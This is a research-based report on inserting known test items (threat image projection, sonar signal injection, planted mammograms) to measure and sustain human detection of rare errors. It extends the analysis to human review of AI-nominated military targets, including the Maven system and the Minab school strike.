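Wolfe and colleagues published that experiment in 2007 as one of seven attempts to counter the rarity effect. They also tried pairing searchers and forcing delays. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of the seven worked, and it came with more false alarms.

The successful method was to insert bursts of frequent targets. In the experiment Chen and Howe describe, participants practiced on 300 images, half of which contained a target. They then searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage without feedback, and 2% of these contained a target. Among these, the researchers inserted ten blocks of 40 images with feedback, and half the images in each block contained a target. Participants then missed rare targets no more often than common ones. Their false alarms also rose, so sensitivity (d′) stayed about the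 same. Two later studies, one of cervical smear screeners and the 2013 one of airport screeners, found that bursts also improved sensitivity. The benefit wears off within a few dozen images.

Feedback on every image makes matters worse. In the pooled data of Caruso and colleagues, the criterion shift was almost one standard deviation larger in experiments where searchers learned after each image whether they were right than in experiments without feedback. This is probably because nearly all of the feedback confirms that an image was harmless, which teaches searchers that targets are rare. The bursts had the opposite effect because searchers got feedback only when targets were common.

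As in the bursts, a screener using TIP gets no message after correctly clearing an ordinary bag. In 200 bags, a screener gets about six messages about inserted threats, plus one after each non-TIP alarm, meaning an alarm on a bag without an inserted threat. Of the two invented screeners from earlier, A, the cautious one, would raise about two non-TIP alarms and B about 19. Most of A's messages would therefore be about inserted threats, and most of B's about false alarms. If the laboratory results carry over, the messages should lead A to raise more alarms and B fewer. That is conjecture, but an airport could check it by tracking the non-TIP alarms of both kinds of screener in its logs after it switches the system on.

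The content of the message may matter too. *The Use of Cuing in Training Tasks* (Annett and Clarkson, 1964) describes an experiment for the US Navy that used five methods to teach people to detect a sound signal. Trainees who saw a light just before each signal later detected more signals and raised fewer false alarms. Trainees who were told only whether each response was right detected more signals but also raised more false alarms. A light that came after every signal, whether or not the trainee had responded, also led to a significant improvement. TIP is closest to this last method, since the screener sees the inserted threat after a miss as well as after a hit. The experiment had only twenty trainees across the five methods, so this is weak evidence.

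Chen and Howe tested something close to TIP in the laboratory. In the Australian state of Victoria, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third decides when they disagree. The researchers wondered whether one reader would be enough if the time saved were spent on extra images that always contained a target. These images came with feedback and raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The researchers told the participants about the extra images because a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists. The participants were young adults, not doctors, and searched for a letter T in the first experiment and for blurred discs resembling tumours in the second.

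In the first experiment, people who saw inserted targets took an average of 23 seconds to declare an image clear, compared with 13.5 seconds in the two-reader arrangement, so the insertions probably made them search longer. Hits and false alarms both seemed to increase, and the evidence for better sensitivity was weak. The second experiment gave much the same result, with sensitivity about equal in the two arrangements. Chen and Howe had hoped to justify a clinical trial but advised against one. Comparing inserted targets with a second reader was a demanding test, and the targets might help more when a reviewer has no colleague checking the same cases.

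### Injected signals in sonar

During the Second World War, British airmen searching for German submarines over the Bay of Biscay noticed fewer and fewer radar blips as their watch went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book on military crews, accuracy in his simulated radar task fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Many later experiments found that the decline often occurred because watchers wanted stronger evidence before reporting a signal, not because they became less alert. They seemed to be learning how rarely signals came.

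Sonar operators do similar work, watching for weak, brief signals that rarely appear, usually without feedback on their performance. In four experiments, Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994), in *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding using signal injection*, added artificial signals to the task, gave the operators feedback, and measured how long people took to detect a target.

In all four experiments, people detected targets markedly faster with the injected signals and feedback. The advantage generally grew as the watch went on, as one would expect if the method counteracted fading vigilance. Participants became more willing to report a target and better at telling targets from noise, and they spent significantly more time looking at the display. A fifth experiment, with trained sonar operators and prototype displays of an advanced system, confirmed the benefits.

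False alarms rose modestly. Mackie and colleagues judged the increase tolerable given the time saved, especially since the operators soon recognised most of their false alarms and reported them as false. Sonar operators can do this because the display keeps running and a doubtful contact either develops or fades.

Mackie and colleagues also showed that having more signals to find did not by itself account for the gains. This fits the calculation above, in which a few per cent more targets should matter little. The treatment combined injection with feedback, so the remaining candidate explanations are the feedback and the operators' awareness that somebody was checking on them. Operators did better with injection and feedback together than in ordinary watchkeeping, and these experiments are the strongest evidence from outside airports in favour of inserted test items.

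It is less clear how far the sonar results apply to X-ray screening. A sonar signal passes, and an operator who looks away will miss it, whereas a bag or a mammogram stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* also draws this distinction between screening and the classic vigilance experiments. Part of the sonar operators' gain came from watching the display for more of the time. A baggage screener already has to look at every image and give an answer, so inserted threats can produce a similar gain only if they make the screener look longer or more thoroughly.

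### Known cancers among the day's mammograms

Nearly all the evidence on rarity comes from laboratories, where a missed target harms no one. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, studied the question in a working hospital. They chose 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancers and 50 that had stayed clear for at least two years, and added them to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Each case had an invented name and identity number, and only one radiologist read it. The system revealed a case as a test only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. No radiologist reported recognising a test case. Because the cases were added slowly, the share of women with cancer in the workload rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%.

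Nine months after the last insertion, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

| | Ordinary work (about 1% cancers) | Laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases reported as abnormal | 20% | 27% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| Response criterion (c) | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two, which pool all the readers. The radiologists were more cautious in ordinary work, as expected from the laboratory studies, but their sensitivity was also lower. The difference in false alarms was small enough to be chance. All six readers in the laboratory found seven of the 15 cancers missed in ordinary work, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so these cancers were visible.

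The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since doctors should try harder with real patients than in an experiment. But the readers in the laboratory knew that somebody would mark every answer, and TIP might work partly through this sense of being watched. The study can't separate this effect from that of prevalence, and the researchers saw no way to do so, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

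As a test of insertion, the study is closest to the "silent" group in the table at the start of this section. The radiologists had agreed to take part in a study, and they learned about an inserted case only when they caught it. They still missed three cancers in ten. Nobody measured their miss rate before the insertions began, so the inserted cases may have helped a little, but they clearly did not raise performance in ordinary work to the laboratory standard. The researchers proposed insertion as a way to audit radiologists and looked to other methods for reducing misses, such as showing bursts of images with many cancers before a session of ordinary reading.

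### Screeners over an hour and over four months

If screeners' attention fades as it did in wartime radar crews, catch rates should fall during a session at the X-ray machine. European rules limit a session to 20 minutes, and Buser suspects that the limit is based on the old vigilance research rather than on studies of baggage screening.

Meuter and Lacherez published the first field study of the question in 2016. They analysed TIP results from an international airport, in sessions of up to 30 minutes. The catch rate fell by 2 percentage points during a session, but only when screeners were looking at more than 5.4 images a minute. As in other cabin-baggage studies, the false alarm rate was missing, so the study could not establish why the catch rate fell.

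Buser and colleagues (2020) tested 71 screeners in a one-hour laboratory experiment. As part of the design, one group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of work, while the other worked without breaks. Performance did not decline over the hour in either group, and breaks made no difference to it, but the screeners without breaks reported more distress.

The screeners' criterion did move, but only as they worked, even though Buser had told them how common threats would be. During the second 20 minutes they raised more false alarms if half of the bags held threats and fewer if one in eight did. So announcing that TIP will insert fictional threats may do little for a screener who never sees one. According to *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, research on searches that demand accuracy has also found that expectations affect people differently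 depending on whether they come from experience or instructions.

In a follow-up field study published in 2023, Buser and her colleagues let one group of screeners at an international airport work for up to 60 minutes in a quiet remote room, while a control group kept to 20 minutes. The study ran for four months, and the analysis covered 22 screeners in the first group and 19 in the control group. The catch rate on inserted threats fell with time only when the load was high. Screeners also became faster and rejected fewer bags as a session went on.

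These studies don't show a steep decline in performance that TIP would need to correct. They also can't show that TIP is unnecessary, because screeners in both field studies were using it, and it may have kept their performance up. In the laboratory experiment, threats appeared in at least one bag in eight, over four times the usual insertion rate. The decline that worries airports might appear only when threats are much rarer and after many more months.

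### What a live comparison would take

The control group in Buser's field study differed from the other group in session length. Both groups had to see inserted threats because the study used those threats to measure performance. Other airport evidence also lacks a comparison group without inserted threats. Catch rates rose at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, but this isn't evidence that TIP helped, because all the screeners had TIP throughout. The FAA's 1996 trial plan had no group that continued without insertions, so any improvement could have come from two weeks of practice. Much of the airport research also has ties to the industry. For example, Adrian Schwaninger, CASRA's chairman, co-wrote all three papers in Buser's thesis.

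A proper comparison needs a surprising number of covert tests. Suppose that TIP raises the share of hidden items that screeners find from 79%, the covert-test result at Buser and colleagues' airport, to 84%. The number of tests each group needs, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level of significance, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two catch rates. This gives about 940 tests per group, or nearly 1,900 for a simple trial of TIP against no TIP. The airport in question ran just under 1,200 in four years, so it would need more than six years. To run all four groups from the table, it would need more than twelve.

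A national agency is in a better position to run the simple trial. TSA was running about 6,500 covert tests a year, enough to complete it in four months if screeners hadn't recognised the testers. It also had an unplanned control group, because some checkpoints had new X-ray machines that ran without TIP. Comparing these with other checkpoints would have been imperfect because the machines also differed, and outsiders can't do it because the covert test results are classified.

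## What changes when the reviewer checks military targets chosen by a machine?

The evidence so far comes mostly from people who search images or displays for something rare. In target review, a machine does much of the searching and nominates objects as targets, and a person approves or rejects each nomination. The reviewer has to reject false nominations, such as a decoy, a protected building or a misidentified vehicle. Most of the public evidence on how this works in practice concerns one American system.

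### What the reviewer receives

The US military relies heavily on the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg reporting, Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data to help staff choose targets and run operations. In a demonstration quoted in a critical opinion piece, Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death*, the Pentagon's chief AI officer describes turning a detection on the map into a candidate target as "left click, right click, left click".

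More people are involved before a strike. Traditionally, intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, commanders and launch crews all take part, and the Maven AI system now comes between the first intelligence inputs and the later reviews. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, which ran that year's strikes on Iran, said that humans always make the final decision to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

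The published figures describe the pace of the whole system and show little about how long a person spends on one target. The US military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* puts at ten times what was possible before Maven. That is one every 86 seconds, but many people were working in parallel and had chosen targets beforehand. Officials told Bloomberg that much of the work of preparing target lists now took several minutes instead of hours. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said in an interview for GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. At ten minutes per target, reviewing 5,000 targets a day would take about 70 people working 12-hour shifts.

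Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. This is one person's experience, and it doesn't show how many of the targets were wrong. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that the software can already run automatically until a person has to approve the target, and that in trials a soldier on the ground gave the approval by phone or tablet.

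Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Matthew Fecteau, a US Army officer, rejects the claim that staff approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review in Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026). He says analysts still verify the intelligence, lawyers check it and commanders decide. But he warns that reviewers may increasingly confirm the model's reasoning without challenging it.

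*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal from the US Army War College by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, describes how a faster review might work. An image classifier, a program trained to recognise objects in pictures, gives each detection a confidence score between 0 and 1. Analysts inspect the detections with low scores. Those with high scores can skip this inspection, depending on how much risk the commander accepts, but a person still gives the final authorisation. Lowrance and colleagues want this because satellites could produce thousands of possible targets within seconds, far more than the available analysts could inspect one by one.

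### A wrong target that passed review

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Most of what is known about the review comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Pentagon had still not published its report in mid-October, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

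The school stood on land that had been part of a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images show walls separating it from the base by 2017, and a soccer pitch and play markings in 2018. In 2019 a US analyst recorded changes at the site in a tool that was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years without updating the database, according to people quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The old entry went into Maven with the other candidates, and Maven's output listed the site as a recommended target for the first day.

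Targeting officials relied on satellite images that were about seven years old and didn't show the school, according to a New York Times report cited in Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 picture of the playground. The officials' images may have been older than reported or not detailed enough.

Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting its flaws, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Centcom had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such reviews were not required but had become routine, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the school.

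People disagree about how much AI contributed. Officials involved in the investigation listed over-reliance on it among several causes, while Fecteau thinks flawed intelligence was the more likely source. Either way, the error was in the building's record, and several people could have passed it on, assuming that someone else or the software had checked it. A test for this kind of mistake would be a nomination with an outdated classification and an old picture, where a good reviewer would ask for a new picture. A fake tank pasted into a photograph would not test for it.

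### What counts as a catch

In target review, the reviewer catches a false nomination by rejecting it or holding it back for further checks before anyone can act on it. The catch rate is the share of false nominations the reviewer catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound nominations the reviewer rejects or holds back. The earlier formulas for sensitivity and response criterion still apply, with the false nomination as the thing to detect. A reviewer who approves almost everything has a high criterion, however well they read images.

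The software would also have to record why the reviewer rejected a nomination. A commander may turn down a target because no aircraft is free. If that target is a school, the refusal saves lives but is not evidence that anyone noticed the error.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes two mistakes that people make when they rely too much on a machine. In an omission error, the person misses something that the machine also failed to point out. In a commission error, the person follows the machine's wrong advice. Adding a vehicle to satellite imagery without any machine cue tests for omission errors, because the analyst has to find the vehicle unaided. Adding a false nomination to the queue tests for commission errors. TIP in cabin baggage resembles the vehicle test, so a high score on it would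 be little evidence that someone can reject a machine's suggestion.

The FAA's checked-baggage trials came closer to reviewing machine-chosen targets, since the screener had to overrule a machine's alarms. The test images in those trials needed invented data, and a false target nomination would too, in this case a plausible confidence score and a file of supporting intelligence.

Test items need an agreed correct answer, so they suit questions about what an object is and whether the law protects it. Two careful lawyers should agree that a building is a school, or that a truck is not a missile launcher. Some bad nominations can't serve as test items because they have no agreed answer. For example, soldiers may attack a legitimate military target only if the expected harm to civilians does not outweigh the military value, and careful lawyers can disagree about whether it does.

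### The two jobs side by side

The target-review column in this table combines reported practice with inference, since militaries publish little about how individual reviewers work.

| Condition | Baggage screening | Target review |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that the reviewer should stop | Almost none with bombs; TIP adds 1% to 4% | Unknown, and probably different at each stage |
| Learning the truth | A bag search settles most alarms, but misses stay hidden | A strike may reveal a wrong approval, but wrong rejections mostly stay hidden |
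| Time | Seconds per bag, in short sessions | From minutes to days, depending on the target |
| Who decides | Usually one person at the screen | Several people in turn |
| Cost of wrongly stopping a case | A search lasting a few minutes | An enemy weapon survives and may kill |
| Cost of wrongly passing a case | A weapon or bomb gets through | Civilians or friendly forces die |
| Likeness of cases | Passengers pack their bags independently | Many nominations come from the same software and records |

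The time reviewers have varies so much because, as Lowrance and colleagues explain, militaries plan some strikes 24 to 96 hours ahead and order others against targets that have just appeared. A reviewer planning the next day's strikes can ask for a new picture, but one checking a mobile missile launcher may lose the target while waiting. A test that rewards asking for more evidence would therefore suit the first reviewer better than the second.

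An armed force should read a catch rate differently from an airport because false alarms have different consequences. An airport can encourage its screeners to raise more alarms and accept the extra bag searches. If a military encouraged its reviewers to reject more targets, some would reject real missile launchers, and soldiers on their own side might die. Test items would therefore have to include sound nominations as well as false ones, so that the test also measures wrong rejections.

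After an approved strike, the military may learn that it was a mistake, but the reviewer may never find out. The database entry had gone uncorrected for years before the Minab strike, but some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the US was responsible. A strike on an empty building might not reveal any error. Shabibi (2026) writes in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that introducing Maven's AI targeting reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Without nominations whose correct answers are known, a military would struggle to produce evidence either way.

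Adding reviewers can help less than expected when they tend to make the same mistakes. If four people each caught 60% of false nominations and their mistakes were unrelated, only about 2.6% (0.4⁴) would get past all of them. But if all four look at the same outdated picture, the share that gets through could be close to the 40% that a single reviewer would miss. Shared review also makes test results harder to interpret. An airport can log each result under one screener's name, but in target review the result depends on where the test item enters the process. Inserting it at the start would test the whole chain, while inserting it at the last step would test only the final approver, and the two results could differ widely.

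Errors in nominations are also likely to come in clusters. Lowrance and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on summer pictures of exposed targets, which will probably make mistakes on winter pictures of partly hidden ones. When the seasons change, the share of false nominations could jump from one week to the next. A reviewer who gets used to a reliable machine in August could be poorly prepared to catch its errors in December. Test items spread evenly through the year would not reproduce this jump in errors.

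### If one nomination in ten is false

If 10% of nominations were false (an invented figure, as the real one isn't public), a reviewer who saw 1,000 nominations would see 100 false ones. Adding 30 false test items would raise the share to 12.6%. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues pooled, 10% still counted as rare, so the reviewer may well be too slow to reject. But an extra 2.6 percentage points is unlikely to make much difference, and the reviewer already sees a false nomination about once every ten cases.

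The main benefit of the test items is that their answers are known. Consider two reviewers, C and D, who each reject 150 of the 1,000 nominations:

| | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
|---|---|---|
| False nominations rejected, out of 100 | 60 | 95 |
| Sound nominations rejected, out of 900 | 90 | 55 |
| Total rejected | 150 | 150 |
| False nominations approved | 40 | 5 |

Reviewer C approves eight times as many wrong targets as reviewer D, but their commander can't tell them apart because each approves 850 targets and rejects 150. If each reviewer also checks 50 wrong and 50 correct test targets, C should reject about 30 of the wrong ones and D about 47.

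Results from 50 false items are imprecise. C's measured catch rate could easily fall between 46% and 74%, so the test would distinguish C from D but not two reviewers of similar skill. If test items made up 3% of the queue, each reviewer would have to review about 3,300 nominations to see 100 of them. An analyst who inspects hundreds of detections a day could do that within weeks, but a commander who approves a few targets a day might never see enough test items for a meaningful score.

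The example assumes one reviewer and a fixed share of false nominations, but in a process like the one Lowrance and colleagues propose, the share would change from stage to stage. Suppose the classifier is highly confident about 800 of the 1,000 detections, and 16 of those are false. The other 200 go to an analyst, and 84 of them (42%) are false. If the analyst catches 80% of the false nominations and passes every sound one, 17 false nominations remain. The officer who gives the final authorisation then receives 933 nominations, of which 33 (3.5%) are false.

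At the final approval step, false nominations are about as rare as threats are for a screener working with TIP. Half of them are errors that the classifier was confident about and no analyst has inspected. Airports began inserting threats because real ones are rare, and that reason applies mostly to the final approver. An analyst earlier in the process may hardly need inserted test targets.

### Do people go along with the machine?

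Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have raised doubts. An operator can have good reasons for deferring to the machine, though people often blame laziness. Jatho and Kroll (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a targeting system that is right 98% of the time and a trained person who is right 88% of the time on the same cases. They ask whether anyone in battle would question the machine or just pull the trigger.

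At these rates, 20 of every 1,000 nominations are false. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the machine's, a reviewer who relies on their own judgment stops about 18 of the 20, but also about 118 sound ones. A reviewer who accepts every nomination is right 98% of the time but catches none of the false ones. The second reviewer has the higher overall accuracy, so the catch rate has to be measured separately. Whether the first reviewer is worth having depends on how many valid targets a commander would give up to prevent 18 wrong strikes.

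Jatho and Kroll add two reasons why people may get worse at catching errors. Reviewers who no longer do the job unaided lose the skill they need to correct the machine. And when a machine draws on more data than people can take in, its judgment will seem better than theirs, so they feel justified only in following it. Their example of confusion between operators and machines is the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's computer had reassigned the airliner's earlier tracking number to a distant fighter jet. When the crew asked about that number, the operator correctly answered that it belonged to a descending fighter, and the ship fired on the airliner.

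*Reliability requirements for augmented reality in visual search tasks* (Monfort, Graybeal and colleagues, 2018), a US Army study, measured how false machine cues affect people. The 140 participants, students and online workers, looked for tanks in pictures of grassland and clicked on each one they found. Software placed tank icons over objects in the scene. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the participants to software whose mistakes were missing icons, so some tanks went unmarked. For the rest, the mistakes were false icons over houses. Each participant used six versions of the software, which were right 25% to 100% of the time, and also searched once without icons.

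When some tanks had no icon, participants never did worse than they did without help. They searched for longer and found the unmarked tanks themselves. False icons did harm even when there were few of them. Although every tank was marked, participants who saw false icons were more than four times as likely to miss tanks as those whose pictures had missing icons, and twice as likely to click on something that was not a tank. As the number of false icons rose, people spent less time on each picture and accepted false icons more readily, which Monfort and colleagues suspect was because they gave up.

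The damage was worst for distant objects, which people found hardest to check. Yet participants' trust in the software hardly differed between the two kinds of error, so asking reviewers whether they rely too much on the machine may reveal little. The results are a reason for concern about queues with many false nominations, but soldiers in combat have more motivation to keep trying than students earning course credit.

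In 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues ran a test for the Australian Army that was closer to a decision to strike. They showed 81 Australian military cadets short films in which a person walked into view and produced a rifle, a gun, a camera or a phone, and the cadets had to shoot or hold fire. Some films carried a correct or incorrect label like those a vision AI produces, and others had no label. The first 54 cadets ignored the labels, so the researchers made the films darker and blurrier for the other 27, expecting them to rely on the labels more.

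The labels had no statistically significant effect in either round, but this is only weak evidence that people ignore machines. Half of the labels were wrong by design, and a sensible person would ignore a machine that was wrong that often. The second round was also small. For an armed man in uniform in the blurred films, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision was 87% with a wrong label and 70% with no label, but even this difference was not significant. Some cadets also complained that the films, at about 20 seconds each, were too long and removed any sense of urgency.

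The model in Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues' paper suggests that cadets shot too readily. It puts the chance of a correct decision at 94% for a uniformed person with a rifle and 32% for one with a camera, so most cadets shot the person with the camera. The paper nevertheless concludes that cadets hesitated to pull the trigger, because in the clear films they were right in 96.1% of cases where they should have held fire and 68.9% of cases where they should have shot.

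The figures are consistent if 96.1% of decisions to hold fire and 68.9% of decisions to shoot were right. On that reading, the cadets shot about four in ten of the unarmed people in the clear films and about half of those in the blurred ones. The camera's unusual shape explains some of these errors. Most cadets who made a wrong decision still felt that it was right, so a reviewer's confidence cannot replace a test item.

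### Planting errors on purpose

Both experiments showed people deliberate machine errors in a laboratory, and neither placed a false target nomination in a working review queue. A military that did so would have reason to keep the results secret, as the US government did with its covert airport tests, so the public record is weak evidence of whether anyone has tried.

Lowrance and colleagues propose checking for omission errors by having analysts search some of the imagery, without cues from the AI, for targets it missed. This needs no invented targets, but an analyst who finds nothing can't know whether there was nothing to find. Adding images of a few vehicles to the same imagery would show how often the analysts themselves miss one.

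Inserted false nominations could also damage trust in a good machine. Many of the Australian cadets said they stopped trusting later labels after they noticed the first wrong one. Reviewers who don't know that some errors are planted might conclude that the machine is worse than it is and start rejecting sound nominations. A message after each test item, as in TIP, could tell them that the error was not the machine's. This would help only if reviewers believed the messages, and a military would have to track how often they reject sound nominations to find out whether the messages worked.

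Another option is to expose reviewers to failures during training. Monfort and colleagues had every participant practise with a very unreliable version of their software, partly because earlier research suggested that trust falls sharply at the first major failure, and they wanted everyone to experience that before the test. They had no comparison group that skipped the practice, so the study can't show whether the practice made anyone better at spotting false icons.

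Since Minab, Palantir has given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. It has found some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work. If it works well, it will remove the easier errors and leave reviewers with fewer, harder ones. It may also encourage the belief, already present at Centcom, that the software will flag outdated information. A military could test the function by giving it outdated records with known answers, then test how much reviewers rely on it by giving them some of the same records with the flags switched off.

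Planted errors would need labels that the rest of the system can read. Lowrance and colleagues want to add every false detection that analysts find to the classifier's training data, so it learns from its mistakes. Without labels, the planted errors could be added too, and the classifier would learn from mistakes it never made.

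## How realistic must an inserted test target be?

A test item measures how well a reviewer catches real errors only if the reviewer handles it like a real case. If a planted nomination looks odd, the reviewer may reject it for a reason unrelated to the target. Researchers have measured how often inserted threats look odd to airport screeners. The nearest evidence for military targets comes from engineers who make artificial images to train recognition software.

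An inserted item can be unrealistic in four ways:

| Layer of realism | Flaw in baggage screening | Flaw in target review |
|---|---|---|
| The object's appearance | A pistol has the wrong colour | A tank has no gun |
| Its fit with the scene | A bomb passes through the heel of a shoe | A truck's shadow falls the wrong way |
| The plausibility of the situation | A gun lies on top of a small purse | A missile launcher stands in a crowded market |
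| The surrounding record | The computer pauses before the image appears | The time, place or confidence score doesn't match the picture |

The examples for target review are conjecture, except the tank, which an image generator actually drew. Airport research covers the first three layers but barely addresses the record. Military research mostly covers the object's appearance, and it measures the effect on software rather than on people.

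### What screeners notice

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, began by interviewing nine screeners about the artefacts they had seen at work. Three kinds can arise when the software chooses a position for the threat:

- In a placement artefact, the threat seems to pass through another object.
- In an alignment artefact, it lies at an angle that doesn't suit the rest of the bag. A bomb tilted 45° away from a flat laptop seems to float.
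- In a distortion artefact, its shape is wrong for its position. X-ray machines distort every object according to where it lies relative to the beam, and the inserted threat has to show the same effect.

Merging the two images can also give the threat the wrong colour, size or resolution, edges that don't match those of the objects around it, or a pale halo. Five of the nine screeners had noticed placement or alignment artefacts, but only one or two had noticed each of the merging flaws, except the halo, which nobody had seen. All nine said that nothing outside the image, such as a noise or a short delay, gave the tests away.

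The researchers then took 600 inserted images from the storage of 14 X-ray machines at a European airport. After an hour's instruction about artefacts, 51 other screeners rated the images on a seven-point scale, with at least 12 raters per image. An image counted as flawed if its average rating rounded to five or more.

| Share of images with | All images | Threat in a bag | Threat on loose items in a tray |
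|---|---|---|---|
| Unrealistic placement | 17% | 3% | 37% |
| Unrealistic alignment | 15% | 6% | 25% |
| Either of these artefacts | 24% | 7% | 45% |
| Unrealistic scenario | 26% | 3% | 56% |
| An artefact or an unrealistic scenario | 34% | 8% | 65% |

No image had an average rating that indicated a problem with its colour, size, resolution, distortion or edges. When a screener reported such a problem, the other screeners mostly disagreed.

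Inserted bombs look much less realistic in trays because a shoe and a wallet leave few places where a bomb could plausibly lie. A packed bag has more plausible positions because an X-ray image often doesn't show which of two overlapping objects is on top.

An unrealistic scenario is one that no attacker would choose, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Even if the software draws the gun perfectly, the screener can find it without searching, so a hit is weak evidence that they would find a hidden one. But plausibility depends on who is carrying the item. A traveller who has forgotten a pocketknife hasn't hidden it, so a knife lying in the open may be realistic even though a bomb lying in the open is not.

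Screeners at this airport caught 88% of inserted threats on average. Even if they caught all of the 34% that raters judged unrealistic, they must have caught about 82% of the rest, because 0.34 × 100% + 0.66 × 82% is about 88%. So the unrealistic images raised the average by at most six points. The images that raters accepted as realistic may still be easier to spot than real threats, which this calculation doesn't account for.

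The raters were looking for flaws and could press a button to see a frame around the threat. When first asked whether each image looked artificial in general, they said yes for only 14% of images, but they later identified an artefact in 24%. A screener with a few seconds per bag may notice even fewer flaws. Screeners hardly ever see a real bomb, so they may not know when the colour of a fake one is wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues also point out that a flaw could affect people who aren't aware of it. Their sample came from one airport with machines that show each bag from a single angle.

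They recommend inserting threats into bags more often than into trays, but still using some trays, because screeners might otherwise stop looking at trays carefully. They also recommend fuller bags and threats that are partly covered or at awkward angles, since the raters found those images more realistic. Such images are usually harder too, so using them would reduce the ceiling effect that makes screeners' scores difficult to compare.

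### Copies and substitutes

A research report in the library of Saint Mary's University in Canada describes an experiment on how closely artificial signals must resemble real ones. In it, 82 university students monitored a task for two hours. The probability of a real signal was 2%, and that of an artificial one was 8%. Some students received artificial signals identical to the real ones, and others received distinctly different ones. The identical signals significantly improved the detection of real ones.

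A likely reason is that exact copies make the target seem more common. Something that looks like the target appears about 10% of the time when the inserts are exact copies, but only 2% of the time when they are obvious substitutes. This fits the laboratory result mentioned earlier, in which frequent water bottles did not help people find rare guns.

The experiment compared the two extremes, but most TIP images lie between them. The result doesn't show how much of the benefit remains when the angle is slightly wrong. Designers can make an exact copy only when they know what the real signal looks like. An airport can copy known bombs, but an attacker may build a new kind.

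### Merging a threat with a bag

Riz à Porta and colleagues suggest combined threat images as a remedy for artefacts. These don't work at a passenger checkpoint because the screener can see the real bags, so software has to merge the threat with whatever bag is in the machine.

An X-ray image records how much of the beam gets through. The Beer–Lambert law describes this as

I = I₀ × e^(−φ)

where I₀ is the strength of the beam before it reaches the bag, I is its strength afterwards, and φ grows with the thickness and density of the material. When two objects overlap, their values of φ add up, which is the same as multiplying the shares of the beam that they let through. If a book lets through 50% and a knife 40%, the two together let through 20%. Averaging the two pictures, as one might with photographs, would give 45%, and the knife would look thinner behind the book than in the open.

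*Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (Rogers, Jaccard and colleagues, 2016) reports that researchers insert threats into X-ray images of cargo containers by multiplying the threat and container images together. This method ignores scattered radiation, which spreads from one part of the image to another. Rogers and colleagues argue that the threat's magnification and noise should also match the container's.

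Some software blends the images without following the physics. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Bhowmik, Wang and colleagues (2019) rotate a threat at random, find the outline of the bag, and try random positions until the threat lies wholly inside it. They then blend the two images, weighting the threat at 90% and the bag at 10%. For the knife and the book this gives 41%, so the knife would look almost the same in front of a thick book as in front of a shirt. A screener who knows how overlapping objects darken might notice this.

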